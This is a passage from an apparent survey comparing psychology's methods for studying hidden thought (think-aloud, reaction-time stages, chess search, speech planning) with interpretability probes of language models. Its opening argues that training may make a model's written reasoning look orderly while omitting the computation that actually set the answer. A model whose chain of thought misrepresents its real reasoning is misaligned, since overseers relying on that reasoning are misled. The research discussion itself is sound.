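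Language models also differ from human participants in their training. Researchers who collect protocols try to stop people from explaining themselves, and use warm-up tasks to break the habit. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote for readers, including many polished solutions, and developers then train them further to give answers that people rate highly. The models' reasoning is therefore likely to resemble Level 3 speech from the start. Ericsson and Simon also note that people keep many thoughts to themselves in company, and that a chess player would hardly tell an opponent their plan. A researcher can remove the opponent, but if training has rewarded a model for reasoning that looks good to a reader, the effect remains even when nobody is reading.

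*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) shows how strongly language models tend to explain, even when imitating a student. The study used 630 remarks that ten students had made while solving chemistry problems. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was asked to play a novice student and produce the next remark. Its remarks were much longer than the students' and followed far more closely from what came before. After a student had said only "Two atoms", the model offered to lay things out step by step and reconstructed the whole problem. Giving it more information about the problem made its remarks only slightly more like the students' and even more coherent. It also overestimated how often the students would get the next step right. A smaller open model showed the same problems.

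Borchers and colleagues attribute this partly to training on expert solutions and partly to models' lack of a human working memory, whose limits make people pause and lose their train of thought. Their experiment covers one subject, uses very simple prompts, and tests how well models imitate students rather than how models reason when they aren't imitating anyone. Still, it suggests that models tend to write fluent, orderly reasoning regardless of the thinking it is supposed to represent, so an orderly chain of thought is no evidence that the computation behind it was orderly.

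Gaps are also harder to see in a model's written reasoning than in a person's spoken account. When a person stops talking in the middle of a difficult problem, the researcher can infer from the silence that something is missing. A model produces a token at every step, so its reasoning can read as complete even where it leaves out the computation that determined the answer.

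## Can hidden stages of thought be inferred from behaviour?

Psychologists can sometimes use response times to detect steps in thinking that people cannot report. A processing stage is a distinct step of computation between an input and a response. Each stage takes time, so a task that needs an extra one should take longer. Psychologists have reasoned this way since the nineteenth century, and their disputes over how much this reasoning can establish also apply to language models.

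### Stages from response times

Scientists once believed that thinking was instantaneous. In 1850, Hermann von Helmholtz found that nerve impulses travel at only about 30 metres per second. *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004) explains that people then began to suspect that thoughts also took a measurable time.

In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders made what Radboud University's *Biography F.C. Donders* describes as the first attempt to time the component processes of a simple task. He compared three tasks. In the "simple" task, people gave one response to one known signal. In the "selective" task, several signals could occur, but people responded to only one of them. In the "choice" task, each signal had its own response. When the signals and responses were spoken syllables, people took about 201 milliseconds in the simple task, 237 in the selective task and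 284 in the choice task. Donders concluded that telling the signals apart took 36 milliseconds (237 − 201) and that choosing a response took 47 (284 − 237).

This calculation depends on the doubtful assumption that an experimenter can insert a stage into a task without altering the other stages. Someone who knows which signal is coming can prepare the response, but loses that advantage when several signals are possible. Some of the 36 milliseconds may therefore reflect lost preparation. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, also objected that the selective task already contains a choice between responding and doing nothing.

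In 1969 the psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed the additive-factors method to get round this problem. The experimenter keeps the task the same but makes parts of it harder. In one of Sternberg's tasks, people memorised a few digits, saw a single digit and said whether it was among them. An experimenter can blur the digit or lengthen the list. Each change slows people down, and the experimenter tests whether making both changes causes a delay equal to the sum of the two separate delays. The table gives invented response times, in milliseconds.

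| Invented example | List of 2 digits | List of 5 digits | Cost of the longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 450 | 600 | 150 |
| Blurred digit, if blur slows only identification | 490 | 640 | 150 |
| Blurred digit, if blur slows every comparison | 490 | 700 | 210 |

Suppose that people first identify the digit and then compare it with the list. Blur should slow only the identification, so it costs 40 milliseconds whatever the length of the list. But if people compare the blurred image itself with each item, every comparison might take 20 milliseconds longer. Blur would then cost 40 milliseconds with two digits and 100 with five. The interaction between the two factors is

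(blurred, 5 digits) − (blurred, 2 digits) − (clear, 5 digits) + (clear, 2 digits)

which is 640 − 490 − 600 + 450 = 0 if blur affects only identification, and 700 − 490 − 600 + 450 = 60 if it affects the comparisons. An interaction of zero suggests that the factors act on separate stages. Any other value suggests that they act on at least one stage in common.

In Sternberg's experiments, each additional digit in the list added just under 40 milliseconds to the response time, and once people had practised, blur added about the same delay for short and long lists. The method does not show the order of the stages or how long each one lasts. It also depends on finding no interaction between factors, and a small experiment could easily miss one.

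### Different mechanisms with the same response times

Sternberg showed that separate stages would produce additive delays. *Overlapping stage models and reaction time additivity* (Miller, van der Ham and Sanders, 1995) observes that researchers sometimes took additive delays as evidence for separate stages, which does not follow if other mechanisms also produce them.

James McClelland described such a mechanism in 1979. In his cascade model, each process continuously passes on whatever it has worked out so far, so people would start comparing the digit with the list while still making out its shape. McClelland found that factors affecting the speed of two different processes should still have additive effects, while factors affecting the speed of the same process should tend to interact. In his model, additive delays are therefore still a sign of two processes, but they do not show that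 one ends before the other begins. A psychologist who found additive delays in speech, for instance, could not conclude that the speaker had finished choosing a word before starting on the sentence around it.

Around the same time, James Townsend showed that a serial system, which does one thing after another, can be indistinguishable from a parallel one. Suppose that checking one digit against memory takes 40 milliseconds on average. Someone who checks four digits one at a time needs an average of 160 milliseconds. Another person checks all four at once but divides a fixed capacity between them, so each check runs at a quarter of full speed at first. If checking times follow an exponential distribution, the first check finishes after 40 milliseconds on average. The other three then share the capacity, so the next one finishes about 40 milliseconds later, and the last finishes at about 160.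 The whole distribution of response times is the same for both people, so no amount of data from this experiment could distinguish them.

Townsend also designed experiments that can distinguish many serial systems from parallel ones. If two processes run in parallel and a person has to wait for both to finish, slowing both should add less time than the sum of the two delays, because the delays overlap. But the test requires factors that each slow only one process. When processes share capacity, slowing one also delays when the other can speed up.

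John Anderson raised a more general objection in 1978. Psychologists were arguing over whether people imagine objects in something like pictures or something like sentences. When people judge whether two drawings show the same object, they take longer the greater the angle between the drawings, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. Anderson argued that a theory of sentence-like descriptions could predict the same times if it included the right process for updating them. Suppose that one theory has a process P that operates on pictures, and that f translates every picture into its own unique description. The other theory can then use the process

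P* = f ∘ P ∘ f⁻¹

which translates a description back into a picture, applies P and translates the result into a description again. Both theories predict the same behaviour. Critics replied that the substitute process might be absurdly complicated or too slow, which is a good reason to doubt it but not one that comes from the behaviour itself. Anderson concluded that only physiological evidence could decide the question.

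### Finding stages in brain recordings

Researchers can learn somewhat more from behaviour by looking at whole distributions of response times instead of averages. If two stages are independent, adding a random time from the easiest condition to one from the hardest should give the same distribution as adding times from the two intermediate conditions. Seth Roberts and Sternberg applied tests like this to four experiments in 1993. The results favoured stages over both a cascade model and a model in which people take one of several routes to a response.

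Anderson later turned to the physiological evidence himself. *The Discovery of Processing Stages* (Anderson, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to measure the number and duration of stages from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity from the scalp. The method assumes that the start of each new stage adds a brief bump to the signal, with its own pattern across the electrodes. The bumps are too small to see on a single trial, and averaging trials blurs them because they occur at different times. The researchers therefore fit a statistical model to all the trials together to find the patterns and timings that best explain the recordings. They repeat this with different numbers of bumps and keep an additional one only if it improves predictions for people whose data they left out of the fitting.

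They applied this to a task in which people judged whether two words came from the same learned pair. The strength of the association between the words mainly affected how long people took to retrieve the memory and decide, and had little effect on earlier stages. In data from Sternberg's digit task, longer lists lengthened a late stage of comparison or decision. Response times alone could only suggest that list length and blur affected different stages, whereas the recordings indicate when the affected stage occurs.

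Similar analyses have given plausible results in other studies. *Thalamic bursts modulate cortical synchrony locally* reports five stages in magnetic brain recordings from 18 people distinguishing learned word pairs from rearranged ones. Fincham, Lee and Anderson (2019) tested an fMRI version of the method on a task whose boundaries they already knew, and it located them accurately (*Spatiotemporal analysis of event‐related fMRI to reveal cognitive states*).

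These methods still assume much of what Townsend and McClelland questioned. *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series* (Weindel, van Maanen and Borst, 2024) developed a version that looks for a sequence of events on each trial. *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference* applied this version to people doing two tasks, but fitted the model only to trials on which the tasks started 1.2 seconds apart. With a shorter gap, events from one task could fall in the middle of the other, and the assumed sequence might not hold. The recordings can therefore help to time successive stages, but they are weaker evidence that the stages are successive. Researchers also have to infer what each stage does from the factors that lengthen it.

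### Reasoning length as a substitute for response time

A transformer normally does about the same amount of computation for every token, so the time a user waits for an answer depends mostly on the number of tokens and the hardware. Response time therefore reveals little about stages in the computation of a single token.

Some other model designs have something closer to a response time for each word. One is Mamba, a language model that keeps a running memory and uses the input to compute the length of the timestep that each memory update represents. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026) reports that these timesteps predicted how long people spent reading each word, even after controlling for how unlikely the word was according to GPT-2. But the timestep is a quantity in Mamba's equations, and a longer one does not mean more computation.

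For transformers, most researchers count reasoning tokens instead. They use reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, compares people's response times with the length of models' reasoning on the same problems. The published study covered seven kinds of problem. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took both people and models the least effort, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most.

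*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and response times averaged .57 within each kind of problem and was .97 across the averages for each kind. The .97 is based on only seven points, so the correlations within each kind are more informative. These ranged from .34 to .89, according to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025).

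These correlations show that many of the same problems are hard for both people and models, but not that both solve them in the same way. The psychologist Marin Dujmović made this objection by comparing a bird with a car. Both take longer to travel farther, but they move by different mechanisms. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a similarity in how effort varies with the problem, not in the algorithm.

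A model might also have learned which kinds of problem usually have long solutions, and write more whenever it recognises one. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to make this less likely by using problems whose form gives few clues to the length of the solution. Each item gave the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. Arthur tested 120 people, each on 40 of the 160 items. After he allowed for the length of the text, which had a large effect on response times, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from .23 to .55. DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, reached .20 when asked to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1 reached .33, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reasoning training may therefore contribute less to the similarity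 between models and people than the figures for reasoning models alone suggest.

The relationship largely disappeared in another domain. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared reasoning tokens with people's response times on 50 items made of invented words. It reports that items that took people longer also took OpenAI's o4-mini more tokens, but not consistently across experiments, and that DeepSeek-R1 showed no such association.

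To vary how much the models reasoned, Hu and Wang ran two of OpenAI's open models on six kinds of problem at low, medium and high effort settings. The correlations with human response times stayed almost exactly the same, which Hu and Wang took as a sign that training fixes how a model distributes its effort. But the setting hardly changed the length of the reasoning, especially in arithmetic, so the correlations were unlikely to change much. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive.

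A finer comparison in the same study is more persuasive. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the numbers in a sum appeared as digits, but not when they appeared as words. The larger model's token counts followed the same pattern. A general habit of writing more for difficult-looking problems would not easily explain this pattern. Like Sternberg's method, the comparison involves varying features of a task to examine how their effects combine, though it does not identify any stages.

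### Long reasoning that leads nowhere

Comparing attempts at the same problem reveals a difference between people and models that correlations across problems do not show. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalysed data from de Varda and colleagues and from the human studies they had used. Models tended to write more on the coloured-grid puzzles that took people longer, with modest correlations of .16 to .30. But among people who attempted the same puzzle, those who solved it spent about 27% longer on average than those who failed, whereas models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones.

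Wang suggests that people often give up on a puzzle when they see little prospect of solving it, while models keep going. The quickest quarter of people's failed attempts involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter, so some people stopped early while others worked hard and still failed. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models, not between one model's successful and failed attempts. On a relational reasoning task, separate analyses found that successful attempts were longer for both people and models, but each model made only five to eight errors. The puzzles still show why a long chain of thought is ambiguous, since the model may have needed many steps or may have been stuck.

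If token counts measured stages, they should also add up. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, gave ten models 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics questions, first separately and then together. A model that worked through two independent questions in turn should use about as many tokens as it used for both separately. The mismatch was 32% to 53% of the expected total, depending on the model. Some of it is presumably noise, even though Zhang and colleagues averaged eight runs, because the length of a model's reasoning can vary greatly between runs of the same question.

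In one example, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to work out a sum and then square the result. Subtracting one count from the other, as Donders did with reaction times, would give the addition a negative duration. When the same operation had to be repeated between one and thirty times, the average token count rose steadily with the number of repetitions. Token count therefore seems to be a reasonable sign that one problem needs more steps than another of the same kind, but a poor way to isolate any particular step.

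### The layer at which an answer appears

A measure based on layers can look inside a single token, where reasoning length cannot. The simplest technique is the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into token scores to an activation from an earlier layer:

scores at layer ℓ = W_U · h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ and W_U is the matrix that normally produces the output scores. The result approximates what the model would predict if it stopped at layer ℓ. Researchers can then find the layer from which the right answer consistently scores above the alternatives. This layer is different from a commitment point, which concerns the steps of a written chain of thought.

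*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) used this "time to decision" on 18 language models, along with related measures on two image models. Some questions had a tempting wrong answer. The capital of Illinois, for instance, is Springfield, but Chicago is much better known. On these questions, models generally took more layers to settle on the right answer. When asked about capitals, a mid-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, typically favoured the well-known city in its middle layers and the capital by the end. The smallest model favoured the well-known city throughout, and the largest favoured the capital throughout.

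The researchers then tried to predict people's accuracy, response times, typing corrections and mouse movements. In many cases, measures of how a model's preference developed across layers improved on predictions made from its final output alone. The improvement varied with the task, and larger models were not always better predictors.

Studies of reading have also linked a model's layers to human behaviour. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), predictions from early layers matched how long people's eyes rested on a word, while those from later layers matched behaviour in a slower task where people chose between two continuations. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) calculates the average depth at which the model's estimate of each word's surprisal (how unexpected the word is) changes, and links this depth to reading time. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measures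 a model's effort by how its predictions develop across layers, rather than by the length of its reasoning.

A transformer's layers are more like McClelland's cascade than a series of stages. An answer often builds up gradually as each layer adds to the residual stream. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes models as guessing early and refining the guess later. When a task has a fixed set of labels, early layers raise all the labels towards the top of the ranking and later layers select one.

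The logit lens can also mislead about when a model has computed an answer. Early activations may hold information in a form that the final conversion cannot read, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, so an answer may be present several layers before it becomes readable. Conversely, *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10. It also notes that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

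### What intervention can settle

Direct intervention removes some of these difficulties. A transformer's design specifies which parts run in series and which run in parallel, so researchers don't have to infer this from response times. They can also check Donders's assumption by changing one activation and recording which later activations change. Holding some of those later activations fixed lets them isolate a particular route to the output.

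Anderson's objection is also weaker for language models. He could pair any representation with a compensating process because both were hidden. Researchers know every weight in a language model, so they cannot invent whatever process their preferred representation requires. They still have to work out what the representation means, and several interpretations may fit the same experiment.

In the earlier example about Dallas, swapping the Texas features for California ones would have changed the answer whether the original features represented Texas itself or only "the state whose capital is Austin". A researcher could separate these possibilities by making the same swap when the model is about to name the state's largest city. If the features represent the state, "Houston" should become "Los Angeles". Each such test rules out some interpretations but may leave others that differ only on prompts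 nobody has tried.

Dividing the computation into stages also depends partly on interpretation. A step in an explanation may span several layers, and one layer may contribute to several steps, so the exact order of the arithmetic does not determine where one stage ends and another begins.

Interventions can also fail in ways that response times do not. They can miss information that the model holds in several places, and they can change the output merely by creating an activation that the model would never have produced on its own. Activation patching reduces this risk, but it may still combine original and patched activations in a way that no ordinary text would.

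## How has planning ahead been measured in people?

Psychologists study planning by changing the task, because they can't directly replace the word or move that a person has in mind. They make a later part of the task harder, set a deadline or move the rewards, and check whether people's earlier behaviour changes. Some of these experiments measure how much of a sentence speakers prepare before they start talking, and others measure how many steps ahead people look when they make a series of choices.

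### Preparing a sentence

According to incremental theories of speech, people plan and talk at the same time. In the most radical version, a speaker starts as soon as the first word or so is ready and plans the rest while talking. Even then, the speaker already has a message to express.

Two measurements help distinguish planning before speech from planning during it. Onset time runs from the start of the task to the first sound, and speaking duration is the time taken to say the words. If an experimenter makes the last word of a sentence harder to find, speakers who plan that word in advance should start later, while those who plan it as they speak should start on time but take longer to say the words before it.

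Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, had people end a sentence with the answer to an addition problem, which made the ending harder to work out. In "The answer is eighty-seven", the opening words are the same whatever the sum, so a speaker could say them while still adding. The researchers varied the difficulty of the tens and ones columns separately. A column counted as hard if its digits added up to more than five, so 21 + 22 was easy in both columns and 21 + 66 was hard in both.

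In the first experiment, which had no deadline, Ferreira and Swets analysed data from 96 students. A third said only the sum, a third put it before "is the answer", and a third put it after "The answer is". All three groups waited about 2.3 seconds before speaking. A harder tens column delayed them by about 200 milliseconds and a harder ones column by about 270, wherever the sum came in the sentence. The students seem to have finished the calculation before saying anything.

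In the second experiment, 50 students all began with "The answer is" and had two to four seconds to start speaking, with a shrinking bar showing the time left and a beep marking the end. Ferreira and Swets also left the problem on the screen while people spoke and mixed in some easier sums. The table compares the two experiments on the same kind of problem, adding two two-digit numbers with nothing to carry.

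| Measure | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Average onset time for "The answer is" sentences | 2,281 ms | 634 ms |
| Delay in onset when the ones were hard | 274 ms | 26 ms |
| Average time spent saying "the answer is" | 460 ms | 750 ms |
| Extra time on "the answer is" when the ones were hard | 13 ms (not significant) | 42 ms |

Under the deadline, people did much of the work while speaking instead of before they started. They were just as accurate and took about a second less overall, so they could also have planned while speaking without the deadline, but had preferred not to. Ferreira and Swets conclude that speakers can choose how far ahead to plan. An experiment may therefore find no planning only because it gave people no reason to plan.

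The 26-millisecond delay is the main sign that people still planned as far as the sum when they were in a hurry. The delay is statistically reliable, but it does not show that they had found the sum before they spoke, because a harder calculation could also delay speech by competing with it for attention.

The two measures also gave different results. Under the deadline, hard tens had no effect on onset but lengthened "the answer is" by 30 milliseconds. When people added a one-digit number to a two-digit one, they started sooner if the tens were hard. Ferreira and Swets trace this to their choice of problems, because the hard tens digits were always 6 or 7, which made them easy to tell apart from the ones. With only one measure and one type of problem, this effect might have been mistaken for a finding about planning.

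An earlier experiment by Marc Brysbaert and colleagues compared French speakers, who say the equivalent of "twenty-five", with Dutch speakers, who say "five and twenty". When adding 21 and 4, French speakers started answering 56 milliseconds sooner if the 21 came first, and Dutch speakers 51 milliseconds sooner if the 4 did. The difference between the languages disappeared when people typed their answers. This could mean that people began speaking once they had the first part of the number. But Ferreira and Swets found a similar preference in English, just short of statistical significance, even though their speakers had three other words to say first. They suspect that people like to plan in the order they will speak.

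Finding a word by arithmetic is unusual, but there is similar evidence from ordinary naming. Zenzi Griffin and her colleagues had people name a pictured object at the end of a stock sentence such as "They saw the ...", and found that when people started to speak depended on how common the object's name was. Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2015) cite several studies that found much shorter plans, in which speakers describing a row of objects prepared only the first one or two before they began. They add that researchers usually can't tell from such studies whether the speaker was preparing the message or the sentence.

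In a 1996 experiment by Antje Meyer, Dutch speakers produced simple sentences containing two nouns while hearing a distracting word. A distractor related in meaning to either noun delayed the start of the sentence, but one related in sound had an effect only if it resembled the first noun. The speakers had apparently chosen both nouns before speaking but prepared the sound of only the first. This suggests that how far ahead someone seems to plan depends partly on whether the experimenter looks for meanings or sounds, and the same is probably true of language models.

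### Words that arrive too early

Slips of the tongue can reveal a plan even without timing measurements. In a well-known example, someone who meant to say "an aunt's money" said "a money's aunt". The speaker must have had "money" available before its turn, because it took the place of "aunt". "An" also became "a" to fit "money", and the possessive ending stayed in place but changed its sound from the "s" of "aunt's" to the "z" of "money's".

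The slip resembles an accidental steering experiment, in which the wrong word enters an early position and the surrounding words change to suit it. The appearance of "money" one word early is better evidence of planning than those changes, which require little foresight. A speaker choosing between "a" and "an" only has to know how the next word begins, which also limits what the same choice can show about a language model.

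In the 1970s the psychologist Merrill Garrett noticed that when speakers accidentally swap two words, the words often come from different phrases, while swapped sounds usually come from words close together. This fits Meyer's finding that speakers choose words further ahead than they prepare sounds. These slips show that a later word can be active early, but not how often this happens, because slips are rare and the people who collect them notice some kinds more easily than others.

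### How far ahead chess players look

Choosing a chess move often requires comparing alternatives, whereas preparing a word doesn't. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) describes experiments from 1938 to 1943 in which players, including some of the best in the world, thought aloud while choosing a move in an unfamiliar position.

De Groot mainly compared five grandmasters with five experts, who were strong club players. He counted the half-moves (turns by one player) in the longest line of play that each mentioned. The averages were almost the same, 6.8 for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the experts. But four of the grandmasters chose a move that would almost certainly have won the game, and none of the experts did.

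De Groot's explanation was that the grandmasters immediately recognised what mattered in the position. To test this, he showed players other positions for a few seconds each and asked them to reconstruct the board. A grandmaster and a master scored 93%, an expert 68% and a weaker player 51%. There was only one player at each level, and the master was de Groot himself.

Ten players are too few to rule out a modest difference in depth. The protocols also captured only what the players said, which De Groot wrote down by hand because he had no tape recorder. Most players told him that having to speak slowed their thinking, and the grandmaster Salo Flohr tended to fall silent.

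Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated the experiment with the same position and 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four levels. The length of each player's longest line again did not differ reliably between levels, but the average length of the lines did, rising from 2.9 half-moves in the weakest group to 5.0 among the masters. So whether strong players look further ahead depends on the measure of depth. The longest line in the study, 23 half-moves, came from a player in the second-weakest group. Gobet suggests that the player kept calculating because he couldn't judge the positions he reached.

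Among the strongest chess players, greater skill may not mean deeper search. Gobet cites a study by Pertti Saariluoma in which masters searched to an average depth of 5.1 moves, but an international master and a grandmaster, who were stronger, searched to only 3.6. In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players and two positions, and found that the strongest players searched faster than experts. A player who recognises good moves and can evaluate a position at a glance needs to look ahead less. Strong play is therefore poor evidence of deep search, in chess-playing networks as well as in people.

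### Estimating depth from moves

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, estimated how far people look ahead without asking them. Their participants played a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers then wrote a program that chooses moves by searching, and adjusted it until it predicted each person's moves as well as possible.

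The program starts by giving any board s an approximate value,

V(s) = Σ_i w_i · f_i(s) + noise

where f_i(s) is the number of times a certain pattern of pieces, such as three in a row, appears on the board, and w_i is the weight given to that pattern. The program values the boards that its possible moves would produce and picks the most promising one to explore. It then considers the opponent's replies, assumes that the opponent will choose the best of them, and revises the value of its own move accordingly. It repeats this many times, discarding moves that look bad. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as an inattentive person might. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play in the resulting tree, counting both players' turns.

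In games among 40 people, the program correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves that the researchers hadn't used to fit it, far more than random guessing would. The researchers compared it with 22 alternatives and found that a program needed both search and oversights to predict people's choices well. They fitted the program only to each person's moves, but the size of its search also predicted how long that person took over each move, with an average correlation of .35. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares that the program considered correlated with where players looked (.54). A program that chose similar moves for unrelated reasons would be unlikely to predict eye movements as well.

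The researchers then had 30 people play over five sessions. Estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a turn per session, and oversights became less common. Deeper planning accounted for 36 of the 90 rating points players gained, and better attention for 46. Depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

Search and recognition, which de Groot emphasised, are compatible explanations, although these results seem to favour search. More experienced players were also better at remembering the patterns that the program uses to value a board, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognising these patterns faster leaves more time to search. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) discusses the study as a contribution to the debate over search and recognition.

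To check that their measure reflected planning, the researchers gave another 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated planning depth increased with the time allowed, as expected, but people played no better. According to the fitted program, they overlooked more patterns when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of searching further. This explanation may be right, but it comes from the same program that the experiment was supposed to test.

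The estimates of depth also depend on the program's rule for stopping its search. The standard version stops at random and gives depths of four to six turns, more than players report and more than earlier studies found. A version that stops when further search is unlikely to change its decision gives lower estimates, and researchers can't tell from people's moves alone exactly when they stop searching. Depth increased with expertise across a range of stopping rules, so the link between depth and expertise is more certain than any particular number of turns.

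### Making people click to look ahead

People's choices reveal little about how they searched, because many different searches can end in the same choice. In one experiment, published in 2022, people chose among eight routes, and they could have considered the places along them in more than 2.7 billion different orders. The experiment made their search visible by hiding the information they needed.

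Participants guided a cartoon spider through a web for three moves. Each place in the web held a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, which stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it and then waited three seconds. They could click as much or as little as they liked before moving. The researchers compared the clicks with those of an ideal planner, which maximises

expected points from the chosen route − λ × number of clicks

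where λ is the cost of a click in time and effort. The value of λ that best fits a person's clicks indicates how costly that person finds looking ahead.

In the first experiment, 95 people clicked on the route that looked best so far 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. The ideal planner did so 75% to 100% of the time, depending on λ. The ideal planner best described 45 participants, while a simpler rule of always exploring the most promising route best described 41. The clicks are therefore clearer evidence that people searched selectively than of why they searched that way.

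A second experiment, with 298 people, varied where the large gains and losses were. When these were at the first step, people tended to check the start of several routes. When they were at the end, people checked a route all the way to the end, even if its first step showed a small loss. People therefore adapted their clicking to the location of the large gains and losses rather than following a fixed habit.

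In these two experiments, people could reveal a place only if they had already revealed the way to it. A third experiment, with 291 people, removed this restriction. People revealed the ends of the routes first when the largest rewards were there. When rewards were equally large everywhere, they nearly always worked forwards from the start, although an ideal planner would gain nothing from this order. The 93 people in a fourth experiment behaved similarly when they planned a road trip, typing the names of cities to look up hotel prices.

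Clicking leaves a much better record of planning than speech or a fitted program, but it may change how people plan. The numbers stay on the screen, so people don't have to remember what they have found. Someone planning a route mentally has to keep track of every place they have considered, and may consider fewer places or forget some before choosing.

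## Can a model's upcoming words be read from its activations?

Researchers can inspect all of a language model's activations and search them for words it has yet to write, whereas a person who plans a route mentally leaves no record of the places they considered. Researchers have found information about later tokens, later paragraphs and the length of a whole answer. It is harder to establish why that information is there and whether the model uses it.

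### Reading several tokens ahead

To look k tokens ahead with a linear probe, researchers run a model on a large amount of text. They save the activation h_i at each position i, together with the token that appears k positions later. The probe converts the activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

p = softmax(W_k · h_i + b_k)

The softmax function makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1. Training adjusts the matrix W_k and the constants b_k to maximize the probability of the token that actually appeared. The language model itself stays fixed. The researchers train a separate probe for each combination of distance and layer, then test it on new text.

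The logit lens, which passes an intermediate activation straight through the model's output layer, needs no training but shows only candidates for the next token. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, extended the idea to later tokens. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, which continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They trained a linear map A that turns the activation at "in" into an estimate of the final-layer activation at "New", from which the output layer can read "York":

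scores for the token after next = W_U · A · h_i

At a middle layer this was right about a quarter of the time, about as often as a probe that predicted the token directly. Pal and colleagues did better by copying the activation into an unrelated prompt and letting GPT-J continue from there. Ordinary prompts such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" worked poorly. With a prompt made of ten trained vectors instead of words, the model correctly predicted the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of adjacent tokens. Accuracy for the token after next peaked in the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to read at the last layer.

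These figures are somewhat inflated. The researchers tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The altered run also received the intervening token, so "New" was already in the input when the model predicted "York". Accuracy also rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next token, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. However, the method did no better on names of several tokens than on other text, so familiar names don't explain the result.

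*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied a version of this method to the choice between "a" and "an". At the position where a model chooses the article, its late layers already contained a prediction of the word after the article. Top-five agreement between this prediction and the model's own later one peaked at around 90%, far higher than at randomly chosen tokens.

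### Whole answers and paragraphs

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They took the activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small neural networks to predict six properties of the response:

- its length
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- the animal in a story
- the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
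- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

The experiments covered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each in a basic version and one trained to follow instructions. Predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the real ones in the instruction-trained versions and less strongly in the basic versions. For the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing, which is right a quarter of the time for the four animals and a fifth of the time for the five answer options. Probes trained on one set of prompts also worked, though less well, on a different set for the same task.

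The models' own estimates were far worse. When the researchers asked models to estimate an answer's length before writing it, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most instruction-trained models did only slightly better. The comparison is a little unfair because the real lengths came from separate runs that didn't ask for an estimate. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that activations contain information about length that a model can't readily report.

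Much of what Dong and colleagues call planning could come from reading the prompt. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" tends to get a longer answer than a request for a date, and a harder maths problem usually takes more steps. They compared their probes with random guessing, but a comparison with a predictor given the same prompt would have been more informative.

The researchers also applied their probes at later points in the response. Accuracy began high, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model first forms an overall plan and then concentrates on local wording. But they trained these probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so the drop might only mean that the model stores the information differently once it is writing.

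Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to recover the content of the next paragraph from the activations at the blank line before it. They used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and about a million texts the model had written. One method copied the activations into another run of the model, whose only input was a blank line, and let the model write from there. The other trained a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, which a separate program turned back into text. The table shows how closely the results matched the real paragraph. A program that compares meanings produced the similarity score, and a language model judged whether the subjects matched.

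| How the text was produced | Average similarity | Same or related subject |
|---|---|---|
| From a blank line only | 0.20 | 4% |
| From copied activations | 0.43 | 43% |
| From the linear map | 0.55 | 76% |
| From the whole preceding text | 0.82 | 99% |

For comparison, a model given only the first five tokens of the real paragraph reached a similarity of 0.50, and one given the first ten matched the subject 51% of the time. Details were much harder to recover. Only 15% of the texts from copied activations and 3% of those from the linear map shared moderately specific details with the real paragraph.

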